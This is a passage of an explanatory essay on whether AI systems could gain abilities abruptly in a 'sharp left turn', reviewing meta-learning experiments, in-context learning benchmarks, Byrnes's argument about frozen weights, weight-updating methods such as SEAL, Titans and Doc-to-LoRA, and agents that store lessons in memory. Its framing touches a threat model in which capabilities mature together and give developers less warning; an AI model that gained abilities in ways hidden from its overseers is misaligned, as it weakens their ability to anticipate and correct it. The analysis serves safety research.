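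The third task used reinforcement learning, with five situations and five possible actions. A different action was correct in each situation. The correct action was rewarded 80 percent of the time and the others 20 percent. An ordinary network that learns the correct action for one situation tends to repeat it in the others, so it stops trying the actions it needs to discover there.

The LSTM showed much less of this staggering in all three tasks:

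| Task | Comparison | Extra time, ordinary network | Extra time, meta-trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | A component against one 50 times stronger | 9 times as long | 1.05 times as long |
| Sum of five sine waves | The fastest wave against the slowest | 6.4 times as long | 1.5 times as long |
| Five situations, five actions | The last situation learned against the first | About 400 times as long | 4.3 times as long |

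The difference came from the earlier training on many problems, which had taught the network what to expect. The architecture was not the cause, since the same kind of LSTM learned in the ordinary staggered order when Rabinowitz trained it on a single regression problem. In both regression tasks, the progress of the network trained on many problems resembled that of an ideal statistician who knows in advance what sort of problem is coming and updates all the estimates together as data arrive.

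The LSTM also needed about a thousand times less data than the ordinary network in the linear task. This bears on the speed condition, because Pope guessed that learning in context and learning by gradient descent were within a factor of ten of each other for language models, and the gap here was far larger. But the LSTM first had to train on 80 million episodes of 20 examples each, or 1.6 billion examples, while the ordinary network trained on 400,000 examples for a two-dimensional problem. The outer training would therefore reduce the total number of examples used only after about 4,000 such problems.

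The LSTMs also learned quickly only on problems like those in training. When a component was stronger than nearly all those in training, the LSTM learned only part of it. An LSTM trained on curves from a limited band of frequencies did not fit waves outside that band at all. A sharp left turn requires abilities that extend far beyond training, which these inner learners did not show.

An ordinary network at half its final performance has learned the dominant structure but not the rest, so a developer who knows the usual order of learning can predict what it will learn next. A meta-trained learner at the same level has partly learned all of the structure. The order of learning would then give less warning, and many abilities could mature together, as in the optional claim by Krakovna and colleagues that capabilities in different domains generalize at the same time. The LSTM still learned gradually,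 improving its estimates with each new observation. The improvement would look sudden only to someone who checked before and after an episode but not during it, and an episode lasted 20 steps in the linear task.

### Whether the ability to learn appears abruptly

Rabinowitz found that the ability to learn in context developed in stages during outer training. Early in training on the sine-wave task, the LSTM could learn only the slow waves of a new curve, and it needed many more training steps before it could learn the fast ones. In the reinforcement-learning task, interference between situations was strong at first and gradually faded. In linear regression, the weaker components became learnable first, the reverse of the usual order. Someone watching the outer training would have had plenty of warning in each case, though in linear regression they would have been misled if they expected the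 usual order.

Small transformers do sometimes improve suddenly during training. In one experiment, von Oswald and colleagues placed each *x* and its *y* at separate positions, as in ordinary text, so that a two-layer network first had to bring them together. The first layer became highly sensitive to the neighbouring position, which they took as evidence that it was learning to copy each *y* next to its *x*. The network's performance then jumped to the level of one gradient step. Training took about ten times as long as when each *x* and *y* were already combined, and the timing varied a lot with the random starting weights.

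This is the kind of bottleneck Krakovna and colleagues described, where one missing skill holds back the others. Copying is useful for many tasks, so a model that learns it could improve at all of them at once. In a large model, however, many such skills form at different times, and the separate jumps in performance could add up to a smooth curve.

Evidence across model sizes suggests that learning from context improves gradually. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, trained a series of language models only on text from before 1931 and tested whether they could learn to program in Python from examples in the input. The models' success rose slowly but steadily with the amount of training computation. In 2022 a reader asked Soares whether smooth scaling laws for in-context learning would change his mind about the sharp left turn. One programming test is much weaker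 evidence than a scaling law, but it bears on the same question, and so far it does not suggest a threshold.

### How well large models learn from context

Most language-model benchmarks are poor tests of learning, because a model may have already learned the answers in pretraining. *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses 500 contexts that experts filled with material models were unlikely to have seen, such as the legal system of a fictional country, an invented programming language and the manual for a new product. Each context comes with several tasks, 1,899 in all, and about half of the tasks depend on the answers to earlier ones. Without the context, a model solved less than 1 percent of the tasks.

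With the context, ten leading models solved 17.2 percent of the tasks on average. The best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7 percent. The hardest tasks required a model to discover laws from data or reason about a simulated environment, and models solved 11.8 percent of these on average. Models often overlooked relevant material, and even the best ones frequently misapplied the material they did use. Performance fell as inputs grew longer. Claude Opus 4.5's score dropped by more than 20 percentage points between the shortest inputs and the longest.

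The scoring understates how much the models learned. A solution counted only if it met every item on a checklist, and the average checklist had 16.6 items. A model that satisfied each item 92 percent of the time, independently of the others, would pass only about a quarter of the tasks. The tests also used models from 2025, and developers have since released much stronger ones. Still, the results show that learning something from a context is very different from reliably using all of it.

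Newer models did not always learn better. GPT-5.2 scored 5.6 points below GPT-5.1, and Dou and colleagues traced the gap partly to GPT-5.2 losing its chain of reasoning in long inputs and violating stated constraints.

Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* measures improvement over a series of related tasks. Its leaderboard covers 12 systems and 301 tasks in six sequences. The top two systems kept their earlier experience in the context. GPT-5.4 earned an average reward of 0.189 this way, compared with 0.148 with a memory tool called Mem0 and 0.104 with a notepad. However, Mem0 scored higher than plain context on average gain, 0.224 to 0.189, so the ranking depends partly on the measure. Keeping raw experience in the context was still a strong baseline for models of early 2026, as long as it fitted.

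### Byrnes's argument against frozen weights

In March 2026 Steven Byrnes argued that this kind of learning has a limit that more context cannot overcome. He distinguishes keeping track of new information from building new knowledge. A person who spends 20 years in a field develops new ways of thinking about it, and later learning builds on them. No set of notes would let a 15-year-old skip those years. Byrnes reserves the term "real" continual learning for building knowledge in this way. His AI examples are systems that change their own weights through experience, such as AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing against itself.

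His main argument is a thought experiment about imitation. He imagines recording a deep Q-network, a system from 2013 that learns Atari games by trial and error, as it improves from random play over a million steps. A transformer is trained to predict the network's next move at every point in the record, then plays on with its weights frozen. He asks whether the transformer would keep improving for another ten million moves, until it plays in ways that don't appear in the record.

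Byrnes thinks a transformer with fixed weights will not learn to imitate a large learning algorithm. An ideal imitator with unlimited computing power could search every possible program, find the learning algorithm the teacher was running, and run it. Training a transformer can only find the forward pass that comes closest to matching the teacher. With its weights fixed, the transformer would have to reproduce in its temporary activations what happens to another network's weights over millions of updates. Byrnes concludes that the only practical way to find out what a large learning algorithm would learn is to run it and actually update the weights.

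He accepts von Oswald and colleagues' result that a forward pass can imitate a few updates. He allows that future models might match what a group of human geniuses could do in a minute, but denies that they could match what the same group would do in a century, sealed off from the world. He also extends the argument from imitation to meta-learning in general, including reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

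In a second thought experiment, a model is trained on data that excludes linear algebra and everything that depends on it, then given several linear algebra textbooks in its context. Byrnes predicts that the model could not answer hard questions that go beyond the textbooks or develop the subject further. Understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrix multiplication, which requires understanding matrices. A human student learns these ideas in order over weeks, and the student's brain changes with each one, while the model's weights stay the same throughout.

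If Byrnes is right, an inner learner that works only through context may be very fast but soon reaches a limit on how much it can learn, so a sharp left turn would have to come from a system that changes its weights. He expects someone to invent such a system eventually, so the argument does not make him less worried about AI in the long run.

### The limit on serial steps

The main technical point of the argument is that a network's depth limits how many sequential steps it can take in one forward pass. Within a pass, information moves only from lower layers to higher ones. A network can do a huge number of calculations in parallel, but a calculation that needs the result of another has to happen in a later layer. In the regression example, each layer took one step, so a network with 100 layers of that kind could take about 100 steps, whether its input held ten examples or ten million. More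 examples give each step more information to use, but they don't add steps.

However, a language model can make many passes to produce an answer, because it runs again after each token with that token added to its input. One reader of Byrnes's argument replied that this removes the limit, because each written token carries a result from the top of the network back to the bottom. A model with 100 layers that writes 10,000 tokens can in principle go through a million layers in sequence. It could work out what a matrix is and write down a good explanation, which its lower layers could then process and use to build the next idea.

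Byrnes answered that the model's notes are only more text, and that the model already could not use the good explanations in the textbooks. On each new pass, it must make sense of the textbooks and its notes well enough to choose a useful next token, with the same weights and the same number of layers. In his view, no text could explain eigenvectors within a single pass to a model that had not been trained on linear algebra.

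Part of this disagreement is about what carries over from one token to the next. Transformers keep the intermediate results for earlier tokens and can use them when processing later ones. But a result computed in layer 40 is available only to the layers above it, so the model has fewer layers left to build on an idea that took 40 layers to work out. If the model writes the idea down, it can use it from the first layer onward, but only in compressed form. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token carries at most about 17 bits.

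The reader accepted this bottleneck but thought reinforcement learning might train models to work around it by writing explanations suited to their own lower layers, trying several versions, and noticing when one had failed. This might be slow and messy, but so was the human discovery of linear algebra. Another reader found Byrnes's case convincing and asked what would happen if a model's first layer could directly read the last layer's results for the previous token. Other readers suggested networks with a large internal state that persists from step to step. Byrnes agreed that such a state could in principle substitute for changing weights, but he doubted that training would ever produce a practical way to use it.

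The argument from depth is sound for a single forward pass, but it does not prove that a model that reads its own writing must fail. Byrnes grants that such a model could imitate any computer step by step without understanding the program. His stronger claim is that, in practice, training will never teach a model to turn its own text into concepts it can build on. Results from *CL-bench* modestly support this claim. Raising GPT-5.1's reasoning effort from low to high, which lets it write more before answering, increased its score only from 21.2 to 23.7 percent. For GPT-5.2, the extra effort made little difference or lowered scores on several kinds of task. But both settings allowed some written reasoning, and nobody had trained these models specifically to teach themselves a new field.

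### What experiments could settle

Researchers could run the linear algebra experiment, and the pre-1931 models are a first approximation to it. The largest, talkie, has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of old books, newspapers, journals and patents, so it had essentially no chance to learn about digital computers. Levine and colleagues showed models in this series a few Python functions and gave them 100 attempts at each new problem. All the correct solutions were either single-line programs or small changes to an example. In the most interesting one, the model was given a function that encoded a message by shifting every letter five places, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus.

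At this size, the results look much as Byrnes would predict, but they are a weak test of the reply to him. The models are small by current standards, saw a handful of examples rather than the whole textbooks Byrnes imagines, and had no training in long written reasoning. Some later text also slipped through the filters, since talkie knows a little about the Second World War. A larger model with the same kind of cutoff, trained to reason at length and given programming textbooks, would come much closer to the experiment the two sides disagree about.

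The claim about imitation is easier to check. A researcher could record a reinforcement-learning agent's training, stop the recording while the agent was still improving, and train a transformer on it. If the transformer kept improving past the level the agent had reached by then, it would have learned something about how to learn. Levelling off near the best recorded play would mean it had learned only how to play the game.

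Byrnes proposed this test while discussing *Towards General-Purpose In-Context Learning Agents*, which a reader had offered as a counterexample. In one of the paper's graphs, the student improves much faster than its teacher. Byrnes suspected that the student had trained on later episodes, after the teacher had found the good strategies, and the reader conceded that the graph did not rule this out. Byrnes has the same complaint about algorithm distillation in general, saying that its experiments rarely distinguish learning a skill from learning how to learn.

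Very small systems can pass a version of this test. Another reader trained a recurrent network to imitate a standard method for choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. The training runs lasted 50 steps, and the network kept learning up to step 100. The method only keeps a running record of how each machine has paid, which is far simpler than updating millions of weights. It would be useful to make the imitated method gradually more complex and find where imitation fails.

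Byrnes also relied on observations that apply only to the models of early 2026. He noted that companies spend billions of dollars on pretraining data, that models do worst in unusual private codebases, and that mathematicians had not yet seen them produce useful new conceptual frameworks. If a later model produced a new framework in mathematics, that would count against the idea that language models only recombine familiar concepts. But it would not settle the linear algebra question if the field was already in the training data and the model therefore did not have to learn it from context.

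How much a model needs to learn from scratch also depends on the task. The reader who defended written reasoning argued that AI research may not require whole new fields, since statistics, machine learning and software engineering are already well developed and models learned them in pretraining. If so, a model could do a lot to speed up AI development even if its in-context learning stayed shallow.

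## Changing the weights after release

Byrnes's argument applies only to models with fixed weights. Researchers have built several systems, mostly at small scale, whose weights change while people use them. Changing the weights does not guarantee lasting learning, because some of these systems adjust part of their network at every token but return to their starting state when the session ends.

### Why new learning can destroy old

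In a standard transformer, attention draws on the current input, while the feedforward layers store much of what the model learned in training. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) describes these as two extremes, with attention adapting to every new token and the feedforward weights never changing after training. Nothing moves information from attention into the feedforward weights, so what the model learns in context is lost when the session ends.

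Developers could keep training the model on its conversations, but new training can ruin what a network learned before. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. They first observed it in tiny networks more than 35 years ago, according to *Teaching AI to learn*, an article from the news site Transformer.

A network with two weights is enough to show the problem. Suppose it predicts *y* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, and its weights are (2, 0). It already gets fact A right: the input (1, 0) has the answer 2. Now it trains on fact B: the input (1, 1) has the answer 4. It predicts 2, which is 2 too low. If the loss is half the squared error, the gradient is the error times the input, or −2 × (1, 1). A step of size 0.5 gives

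(2, 0) − 0.5 × (−2, −2) = (3, 1)

The network now gets B right, since 3 + 1 = 4, but its answer to A has changed from 2 to 3. The weights (2, 2) fit both facts exactly, so the network could have represented both. Its answer to A became wrong because the gradient depended only on B.

The usual remedies also work in this example. Replay mixes old examples with new ones. If training alternates between A and B, the error on A after each round falls from 1 to 0.75 to 0.56, and the weights approach (2, 2). A second remedy allows only updates that don't change old answers, which here means adjusting *w*₂ and not *w*₁. A third stores the change, (1, 1), separately from the original weights, so that removing it restores the correct answer to A.

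If B's input had been (0, 1), the two facts would have used different weights and there would have been no conflict. This is partly why wider networks forget less. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* explains that their gradients for different tasks overlap less, and argues that forgetting is a smaller problem than researchers once thought. The inner layers often still hold the old knowledge, and retraining the output layers can recover it. Language models also go through several very different stages of training, which would not work if each stage erased the one before.

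Transformer, by contrast, reports some evidence that larger language models forget more. The two claims may be compatible if larger models forget a smaller share of what they know but more in total, because they know more. A model that keeps learning must also avoid the opposite problem, loss of plasticity, in which earlier training makes a network worse at learning later tasks. Common techniques such as weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights, reduce this loss considerably.

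### Training on the task at hand

Test-time training updates a model's weights by gradient descent on the input itself. The model receives a task with a few solved examples, trains briefly on those examples and altered copies of them, and then answers. The next task starts from the original weights.

To keep this cheap, researchers usually train a small add-on called an adapter. The most common kind, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves a weight matrix *W* alone and adds a correction to it:

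*W*′ = *W* + *s* · *BA*

Here *s* is a scaling factor, and *B* and *A* are long, thin matrices. If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. At a rank of 8, *B* has eight columns and *A* has eight rows, so the adapter contains only 65,536 weights.

In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) tried test-time training on ARC, a set of grid puzzles in which a few examples demonstrate a hidden rule. They used a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and eight puzzles that it had not trained on. The model solved none of them from context alone and all eight after test-time training with settings chosen by people. The researchers had picked puzzles that the model could solve with good settings, which makes the perfect score less impressive. But the comparison does show that a few minutes of gradient descent can let a small model use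 information in examples that it could not use in context.

The researchers also let the model choose its own settings, such as the learning rate and whether to add rotated or flipped copies of the examples. It succeeded in 20 percent of 40 attempts. After reinforcement learning rewarded the choices that worked on other puzzles, it succeeded in 72.5 percent.

### Models that write their own training data

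The same project, SEAL, used this approach to store facts permanently. The model reads a passage and writes a list of the passage's implications, which the researchers call a self-edit. Gradient descent then trains an adapter on that list. To teach the model to write useful self-edits, the researchers had it write five for each passage, trained a separate copy on each, and quizzed the copies without showing them the passage. They then trained the model to produce more self-edits like the one whose copy scored highest. This took two rounds of 50 passages each.

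They tested a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on questions about new passages that it could no longer see:

| Training on a single passage | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 32.7% |
| The passage itself | 33.5% |
| The passage and the model's own implications, before reinforcement learning | 39.7% |
| The passage and implications written by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% |
| SEAL | 47.0% |

Training on the raw passage did almost nothing, although the model could answer such questions when given the passage. Training on restatements of the material improved the results. The wording of the request mattered at least as much as the reinforcement learning. When Zweiger and colleagues asked the model to rewrite the passage in several ways instead of listing implications, it scored 49.4 percent without reinforcement learning and 55.6 percent with it. When they trained on 200 passages together, SEAL's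 score fell to 43.8 percent, probably because the updates interfered with one another.

The SEAL paper also applied eight self-edits in a row and retested the earlier passages after each one. Performance on those passages declined gradually but did not collapse. SEAL's training did not reward the model for keeping old knowledge, so later methods could improve on this baseline.

SEAL gives the model less control than its name suggests. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out that a self-edit could in principle be any program that changes the system, but SEAL's self-edits contain only training data and settings for a fixed update procedure. SEAL also needs questions with known answers for every passage it trains on, which people rarely supply when they use a model for ordinary work.

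### Networks whose parts change at different rates

SEAL stops to train on each passage. Titans, a design from Google, learns while it reads. Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, add a small memory network to a transformer. The model turns each token into a key and a value, and the memory network adjusts its own weights so that the key will retrieve the value later. The other weights stay fixed. The update rule is

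*M*ₜ = (1 − *α*) · *M*ₜ₋₁ + *S*ₜ

*S*ₜ = *η* · *S*ₜ₋₁ − *θ* · (gradient of the memory's error)

*M* stands for the memory's weights. The gradient is large when the memory predicts the value badly, and the researchers treat its size as a measure of surprise. *S* carries some of that surprise over to the next token, since the tokens after a surprising event are often worth remembering too. For each token, the model sets how much to forget (*α*), how long surprise lasts (*η*) and how strongly to learn (*θ*).

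Suppose the memory *M* is a single number that starts at 0 and has to link a key of 1 to a value of 1. The error is (*M* − 1)², so its gradient is −2. With *θ* = 0.25, *S* is 0.5 and *M* rises to 0.5. If the second token repeats the pair, the gradient is −1. With *η* = 0.5 and *α* = 0.1, *S* is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, and *M* becomes 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.95, close to the correct value of 1.

The largest Titans model had 760 million parameters. In the hardest of three tests that required finding one fact in a 16,000-token text, the best version succeeded 95.2 percent of the time, while three other designs that compress their input into a fixed-size memory scored zero. In a version that used only the memory network, removing the forgetting term *α* lowered accuracy on long texts from 92.7 to 85.6 percent, so a memory of limited size apparently works better if it can discard things.

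Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri (2025) rebuilt the design in *Titans Revisited* because Google had not released its code. They confirmed that the memory helped, then froze the rest of the model and let only the memory learn from new articles. After 50 passes through the data, accuracy had changed only in the fourth decimal place, and after that it slowly got worse. One possible reason is that the frozen parts could not use what the memory had learned. Their models were small and read short chunks of text, so a larger version might do better.

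Titans does not normally carry anything over to the next session, so in the toy example *M* would go back to 0. *ATLAS* (2025), which presents a later design of this kind, prefers the term "test time memorization" to "test time training" because typically no learning survives once the memory is cleared. Behrouz and colleagues class such methods as a form of in-context learning, even though weights change.

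Nested Learning proposes a middle ground between memory that changes constantly and memory that never changes. It replaces each feedforward layer with a chain of blocks that update on different schedules. Each block adds up its gradients over a fixed number of tokens, then updates its weights once. If a fast block updates every 100 tokens and a slow one every 10,000, a million tokens produce 10,000 updates in the fast block and 100 in the slow one. When new material overwrites something in the fast block, the slow block may still hold what was overwritten. Training also links the blocks' starting weights, which gives the fast block a way to recover what it lost.

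*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes the main test of forgetting. The researchers took a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, replaced its feedforward layers with these chains, and trained it on another 15 billion tokens. The model then had to learn two languages with few speakers, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other. An ordinary model learning from context lost most of its ability in the first language once it started learning the second. With three levels of blocks, the new model did nearly as well as if it had learned only one language. Bing Liu, a computer scientist who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that the method was not a breakthrough and probably just makes a model "forget a little bit less".

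### Turning a document into an adapter

All these methods use some form of gradient descent to change the weights. A hypernetwork, a network that outputs weights for another network, can produce an adapter from a document without gradient descent.

*Doc-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, 2026), from the company Sakana AI, builds on a slower method called context distillation, which uses two copies of the same model. One copy answers questions about a document in its context. The other doesn't have the document, and gradient descent adjusts its adapter until its answers match the first copy's. This has to be repeated for every document. The researchers instead trained a hypernetwork with 309 million parameters on about 3 million texts to predict a suitable adapter for any text. The adapters were for Google's Gemma 2 model with 2 billion parameters.

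On 100 reading-comprehension examples, the adapted model reached 87 percent of the score it would have had with the passage in its context. Writing the adapter took about a tenth of a second. Context distillation with 100 practice questions per passage reached only 65 percent and took more than ten minutes, though the researchers expect distillation would score higher than the adapter with enough questions. On longer documents, the hypernetwork did clearly better than distillation on one benchmark and slightly worse on another.

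The hypernetwork also damaged the model's existing knowledge more than context distillation did. Charakorn and colleagues gave the hypernetwork an irrelevant text, "You are a useful assistant.", and then asked the model ordinary questions without the passages. The model's score fell from 0.201 to 0.096, while context distillation left it about the same. The hypernetwork had trained only on questions about the document it had just read, so it may have learned to treat every question as being about that document. Adding unrelated questions to the training might fix this, but they did not test it.

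The method has since been applied to models with far more than 2 billion parameters. *Internalizer* (October 2026) uses it on DeepSeek v4 Flash, which has 284 billion. After the hypernetwork read an unseen document of up to 4,096 tokens, the model's next-token predictions for that document were correct 84.9 percent of the time, about 22 percentage points more than without the adapter. This tests recall, which is easier than reasoning with the material. *vSFT* (November 2026) comes closer to learning on the job, since its agent repeatedly updates its weights through such adapters in response to a supervisor's spoken or written feedback.

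### The effect on speed and retention

These methods differ greatly in how long an update takes and what is left of it afterwards:

| Method | Time or frequency of updates | What lasts after the session |
|---|---|---|
| Test-time training | Half a minute to a few minutes per task | Nothing |
| SEAL | 30 to 45 seconds per self-edit, including a test | The new weights, though later edits erode them |
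| Titans | Continuous while reading | Normally nothing |
| Nested Learning | From frequent to rare, depending on the block | Only what the operator saves |
| Doc-to-LoRA | Less than a second per document | An adapter that the operator can load again |

Titans takes many steps, so *N* in the earlier formula is large, but *r*, the share of learning that survives, is zero between sessions. SEAL has a positive *r*, but its steps are ordinary gradient descent, so it has no clear speed advantage over a developer who trains on the same material.

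Doc-to-LoRA is the most relevant to a sharp left turn because its changes are both fast and lasting, but its gains are narrow. It is trained to match the same model with the document in its context, so the adapter mostly preserves what the model could already get from reading. Because the original model reads every document, an adapter made from one textbook does not help the hypernetwork process the next. An operator could therefore store 1,000 adapters without making the system better at learning, which falls short of the retention condition.

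A developer could try to remove this limit by having the adapted model read the next document. Errors might then build up from one adapter to the next, or the model might understand things it could not have understood at the start. An experiment with a series of textbooks, each depending on the last, would help distinguish these outcomes and would also bear on Byrnes's claim that building new concepts requires changing the weights.

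### How close effective weight-based learning is

According to *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, no leading general-purpose model in early 2026 updated its weights during use. Some companies do retrain a shared model often. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, uses reinforcement learning on data from real use to update its Composer model as often as every five hours. The outer optimizer still makes these updates, though more often than usual, and the weights do not change between them.

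The overhang essay argues that most of the components of more powerful AI already exist. Leading models know more than any person, and they can pick up a new notation or style from a handful of examples. But they lack a way to store what they learn in context in their weights. If a method such as Nested Learning made this possible at scale, models could accumulate skills over weeks of work, and their abilities might rise suddenly. The essay compares this to the effect of reinforcement learning on reasoning models from late 2024.

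Transformer reports that in 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said there was some evidence that continual learning was easier than it seemed, and that his colleague Sholto Douglas expected a satisfying solution in 2026. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thought a solution would take more than a few years. Ali Behrouz, Nested Learning's lead author, said his results might be enough but doubted it.

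In terms of the formula, the overhang argument is that *N* × *g*_in is already large and only *r* is missing. This is plausible for facts and conventions, which models learn well from context. It is less convincing for difficult new material, which the models that Dou and colleagues tested often misapplied. Saving what a model has misunderstood will not make it more capable. The newer models of late 2026 may learn more from context, which would strengthen the case for an overhang.

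Sceptics also point out that a person or a system has to decide what is worth learning. In the experiments with SEAL and Doc-to-LoRA, people chose the documents and the training included suitable questions. Deployment produces conversations in which users are often wrong and some are malicious, and it may take months to find out whether a piece of advice was good. Liu told Transformer that a system with human-level learning would have to gather its own training data from arbitrary experiences and work out what problem it was trying to solve, and that nobody had demonstrated this. A reader of the overhang essay added that models have hardly any examples to learn this from, because books and web pages seldom record someone failing, getting feedback and improving.

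The other difficulty is keeping general ability intact. The evidence here is more encouraging, since scale, pretraining, replay and removable adapters all reduce forgetting. But a good learner also builds on what it knows, the way a mathematician who has mastered hundreds of concepts learns the next one faster. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* identifies this cumulative learning as the area where language models are weakest. The essay leaves open whether combining notes, retrieval and distillation would be enough or whether something more fundamental has to change.

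Cost will also affect where such systems appear first. Providers serve many users from a single copy of the weights, which they can't do if each user's weights are different. Small adapters ease the problem, but in the full Nested Learning design nearly all the parameters can change in each session. The overhang essay therefore predicts that early uses will be where many people can share an update, such as at a company that maintains one model trained on its own code and documents.

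## Acquiring and storing skills during deployment

An agent can also store what it learns as text, which avoids the need to keep different weights for each user. It writes files during or after a session, and its scaffolding loads some of them into the context of later sessions. The weights stay fixed, so the agent still learns in context within each session, but the files preserve some of what it learned.

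The files can hold full records of past attempts, short lessons, step-by-step procedures, or programs that the agent can run again as tools. Voyager, a 2023 agent that played Minecraft, kept a library of programs it had written and called them from newer programs. *Skill∞* (Tao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) notes that the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode now all load such material in the same format, called a skill. A skill is a folder with a file of instructions and, optionally, scripts and reference documents. The agent at first sees only each skill's name and description, and opens the folder if the skill looks useful.

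### One cycle of learning from experience

In *ReasoningBank*, Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025) built a memory that covers every step from an attempt to a reusable lesson. Suppose their agent operates a shop's website, and a user asks when a certain customer placed their first order.

1. The agent opens the customer's page, reads a list of recent orders and reports the oldest one.
2. A language model reads the record of the attempt and judges whether it succeeded, without access to the correct answer. It notices that the list covered only recent orders and marks the attempt as a failure.
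3. The model writes a lesson with a title, a one-sentence description and the advice itself. Here the advice is to open the full order history before answering questions about first or last orders.
4. The software adds the lesson to the memory.
5. When the next task arrives, the software retrieves the stored lessons that are closest to it in meaning.
6. If the task is to find a customer's total spending, this lesson may be among them. The scaffolding puts it into the agent's instructions, and the agent opens the full history first.
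7. The new attempt leads to further lessons, which may extend or correct the old one.

ReasoningBank only adds lessons and never edits them, so it stores newer versions alongside older ones. Ouyang and colleagues followed one strategy, for finding information about a particular user, through several versions. The agent was first advised to look for navigation links, then to recheck identifiers, then to use search and filters, and finally to compare its results with the task's requirements.

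Other systems rewrite what they have stored. *Use and Disuse* (2026) gives an example from ALFWorld, a simulated household. An agent ran out of moves while looking for an apple and a potato. After finding the same kinds of object in later episodes, it revised its notes to attribute the earlier failures to the number of moves that searching took.

### Gains over the same agent without memory

Ouyang and colleagues tested their memory system on WebArena, a set of about 680 tasks on websites such as a shop and a discussion forum. The agent worked through the tasks in sequence, starting with an empty memory. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, it succeeded on 48.8 percent of tasks with memory and 40.5 percent without. Memory raised the success rate by 7.2 points with Gemini 2.5 Pro and by 4.6 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agents also needed fewer steps when they had memory.

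Lessons from failures contributed to these gains. On the shopping tasks, Flash succeeded 46.5 percent of the time when it stored lessons only from successes and 49.7 percent when it also stored them from failures. Memory helped much less on unfamiliar kinds of website. On the hardest part of a benchmark called Mind2Web, it raised the share of tasks that Flash completed from 1.0 to 1.6 percent.

*Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) stores lessons as a "playbook" of short entries. Each entry has counters for how often the agent found it helpful or harmful. The model attempts a task, extracts lessons from the attempt, and turns them into new entries. Ordinary software merges these into the playbook, so the model never rewrites the whole thing.

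They tried this on AppWorld, where agents write code to operate everyday applications such as email. DeepSeek-V3.1 averaged 42.4 percent without the playbook, 56.1 percent when it updated the playbook after each test task, and 59.5 percent when it had also practised on training tasks beforehand. It never saw the correct answers, but it could see whether its code ran. On a financial labelling task where it had no such signal, the playbook lowered accuracy from 70.7 to 67.3 percent.

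These experiments used models from 2025. Researchers from UC Berkeley, Snorkel AI and the University of Wisconsin-Madison tested newer ones in *Continual Learning Bench*, which measures learning more directly by running each system twice. In one run the system keeps its memory from problem to problem, and in the other the researchers reset it before every problem. The benchmark then calculates

normalized gain = (score with memory − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

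If a system scores 0.40 without memory and 0.55 with it, and the maximum score is 1, its gain is 0.15/0.60, or 25 percent of the possible improvement. Parth Asawa, one of the benchmark's developers, said in the talk *Beyond Static Intelligence* (2026) that they use this measure because a strong model can earn a high total score without learning anything along the way.

One of the benchmark's six sequences consists of 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with obscure table names. The agent may make up to 15 exploratory queries per question and scores higher for using fewer, so it benefits from remembering how the tables work. Halfway through, the researchers rename tables and reformat columns, so some of what the agent has learned is no longer true.

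The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its entire history in the context, achieved 25.4 percent of the possible improvement across the six sequences. With GPT-5.4, the playbook method that had worked well on AppWorld achieved only 8.6 percent, while keeping the history in the context achieved 20.1 percent. The margins of error overlap for several of the top systems, but none came close to using all the available experience.

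The timing and size of the gains varied by task. When Sonnet 4.6 forecast sales, memory improved its results by the third problem, and the improvement then held. It improved steadily when mapping radio transmitters over 90 scans. It gained almost nothing in three other sequences, on epidemiology, poker and a software codebase.

Asawa described two of the failures. A model that had forecast sales too high overcorrected, then went straight back to its original mistake instead of trying something in between. In the epidemiology task, an agent dismissed some definitions as belonging to a different study, although they applied to the one it was working on.

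A plateau is partly built into these tests. The radio task has 13 channels, and once an agent has found them all, it has nothing left to discover. The sequences can therefore test whether an agent learns from its first few dozen problems, but not whether it could keep learning for a year.

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) is a broader test, with 120 tasks that professionals wrote from their own work. Each task has five levels that build on one another, and an agent must pass each level to reach the next. The agents kept their memory across all 120 tasks while their weights stayed fixed. The best system, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, passed 47.7 percent of the 600 levels, even with feedback and a second try at each level. It completed all five levels in 28 of the 120 tasks.

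The researchers did not also run the exam with the memory reset before each task, so these scores combine learning with the ability the agents already had. Six models passed more levels with the Hermes-Agent scaffold than with OpenClaw, by an average of 11.4 percentage points. Better memory may explain part of the gap, but the scaffolds could differ in many other ways.

### How rewriting damages a memory

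Longer experiments suggest that more experience can make a memory worse. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) took 19 grid puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve without any memory. They showed it the correct solutions one at a time and had it update a set of written lessons after each. After ten rounds, with these lessons in its context, it solved only a little over half of the puzzles. When it wrote its lessons from all 19 solutions at once, it still solved every puzzle.

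They also let a coding agent manage its own memory, with full freedom to inspect, revise and delete entries. All four models they tried improved at first and then declined:

| Model | Without memory | Best score with memory | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

Sonnet 5 still finished 8 points above where it started, so memory helped it overall. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro would have done better without memory.

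The damage came from how the models summarised. They merged lessons from different kinds of problem, or dropped the conditions under which a lesson applied. In an online shopping simulation, an agent's results improved after the deletion of a single stored procedure, which had led it to keep clicking "Next" instead of buying the product. Each update also started from the previous summaries, so errors accumulated.

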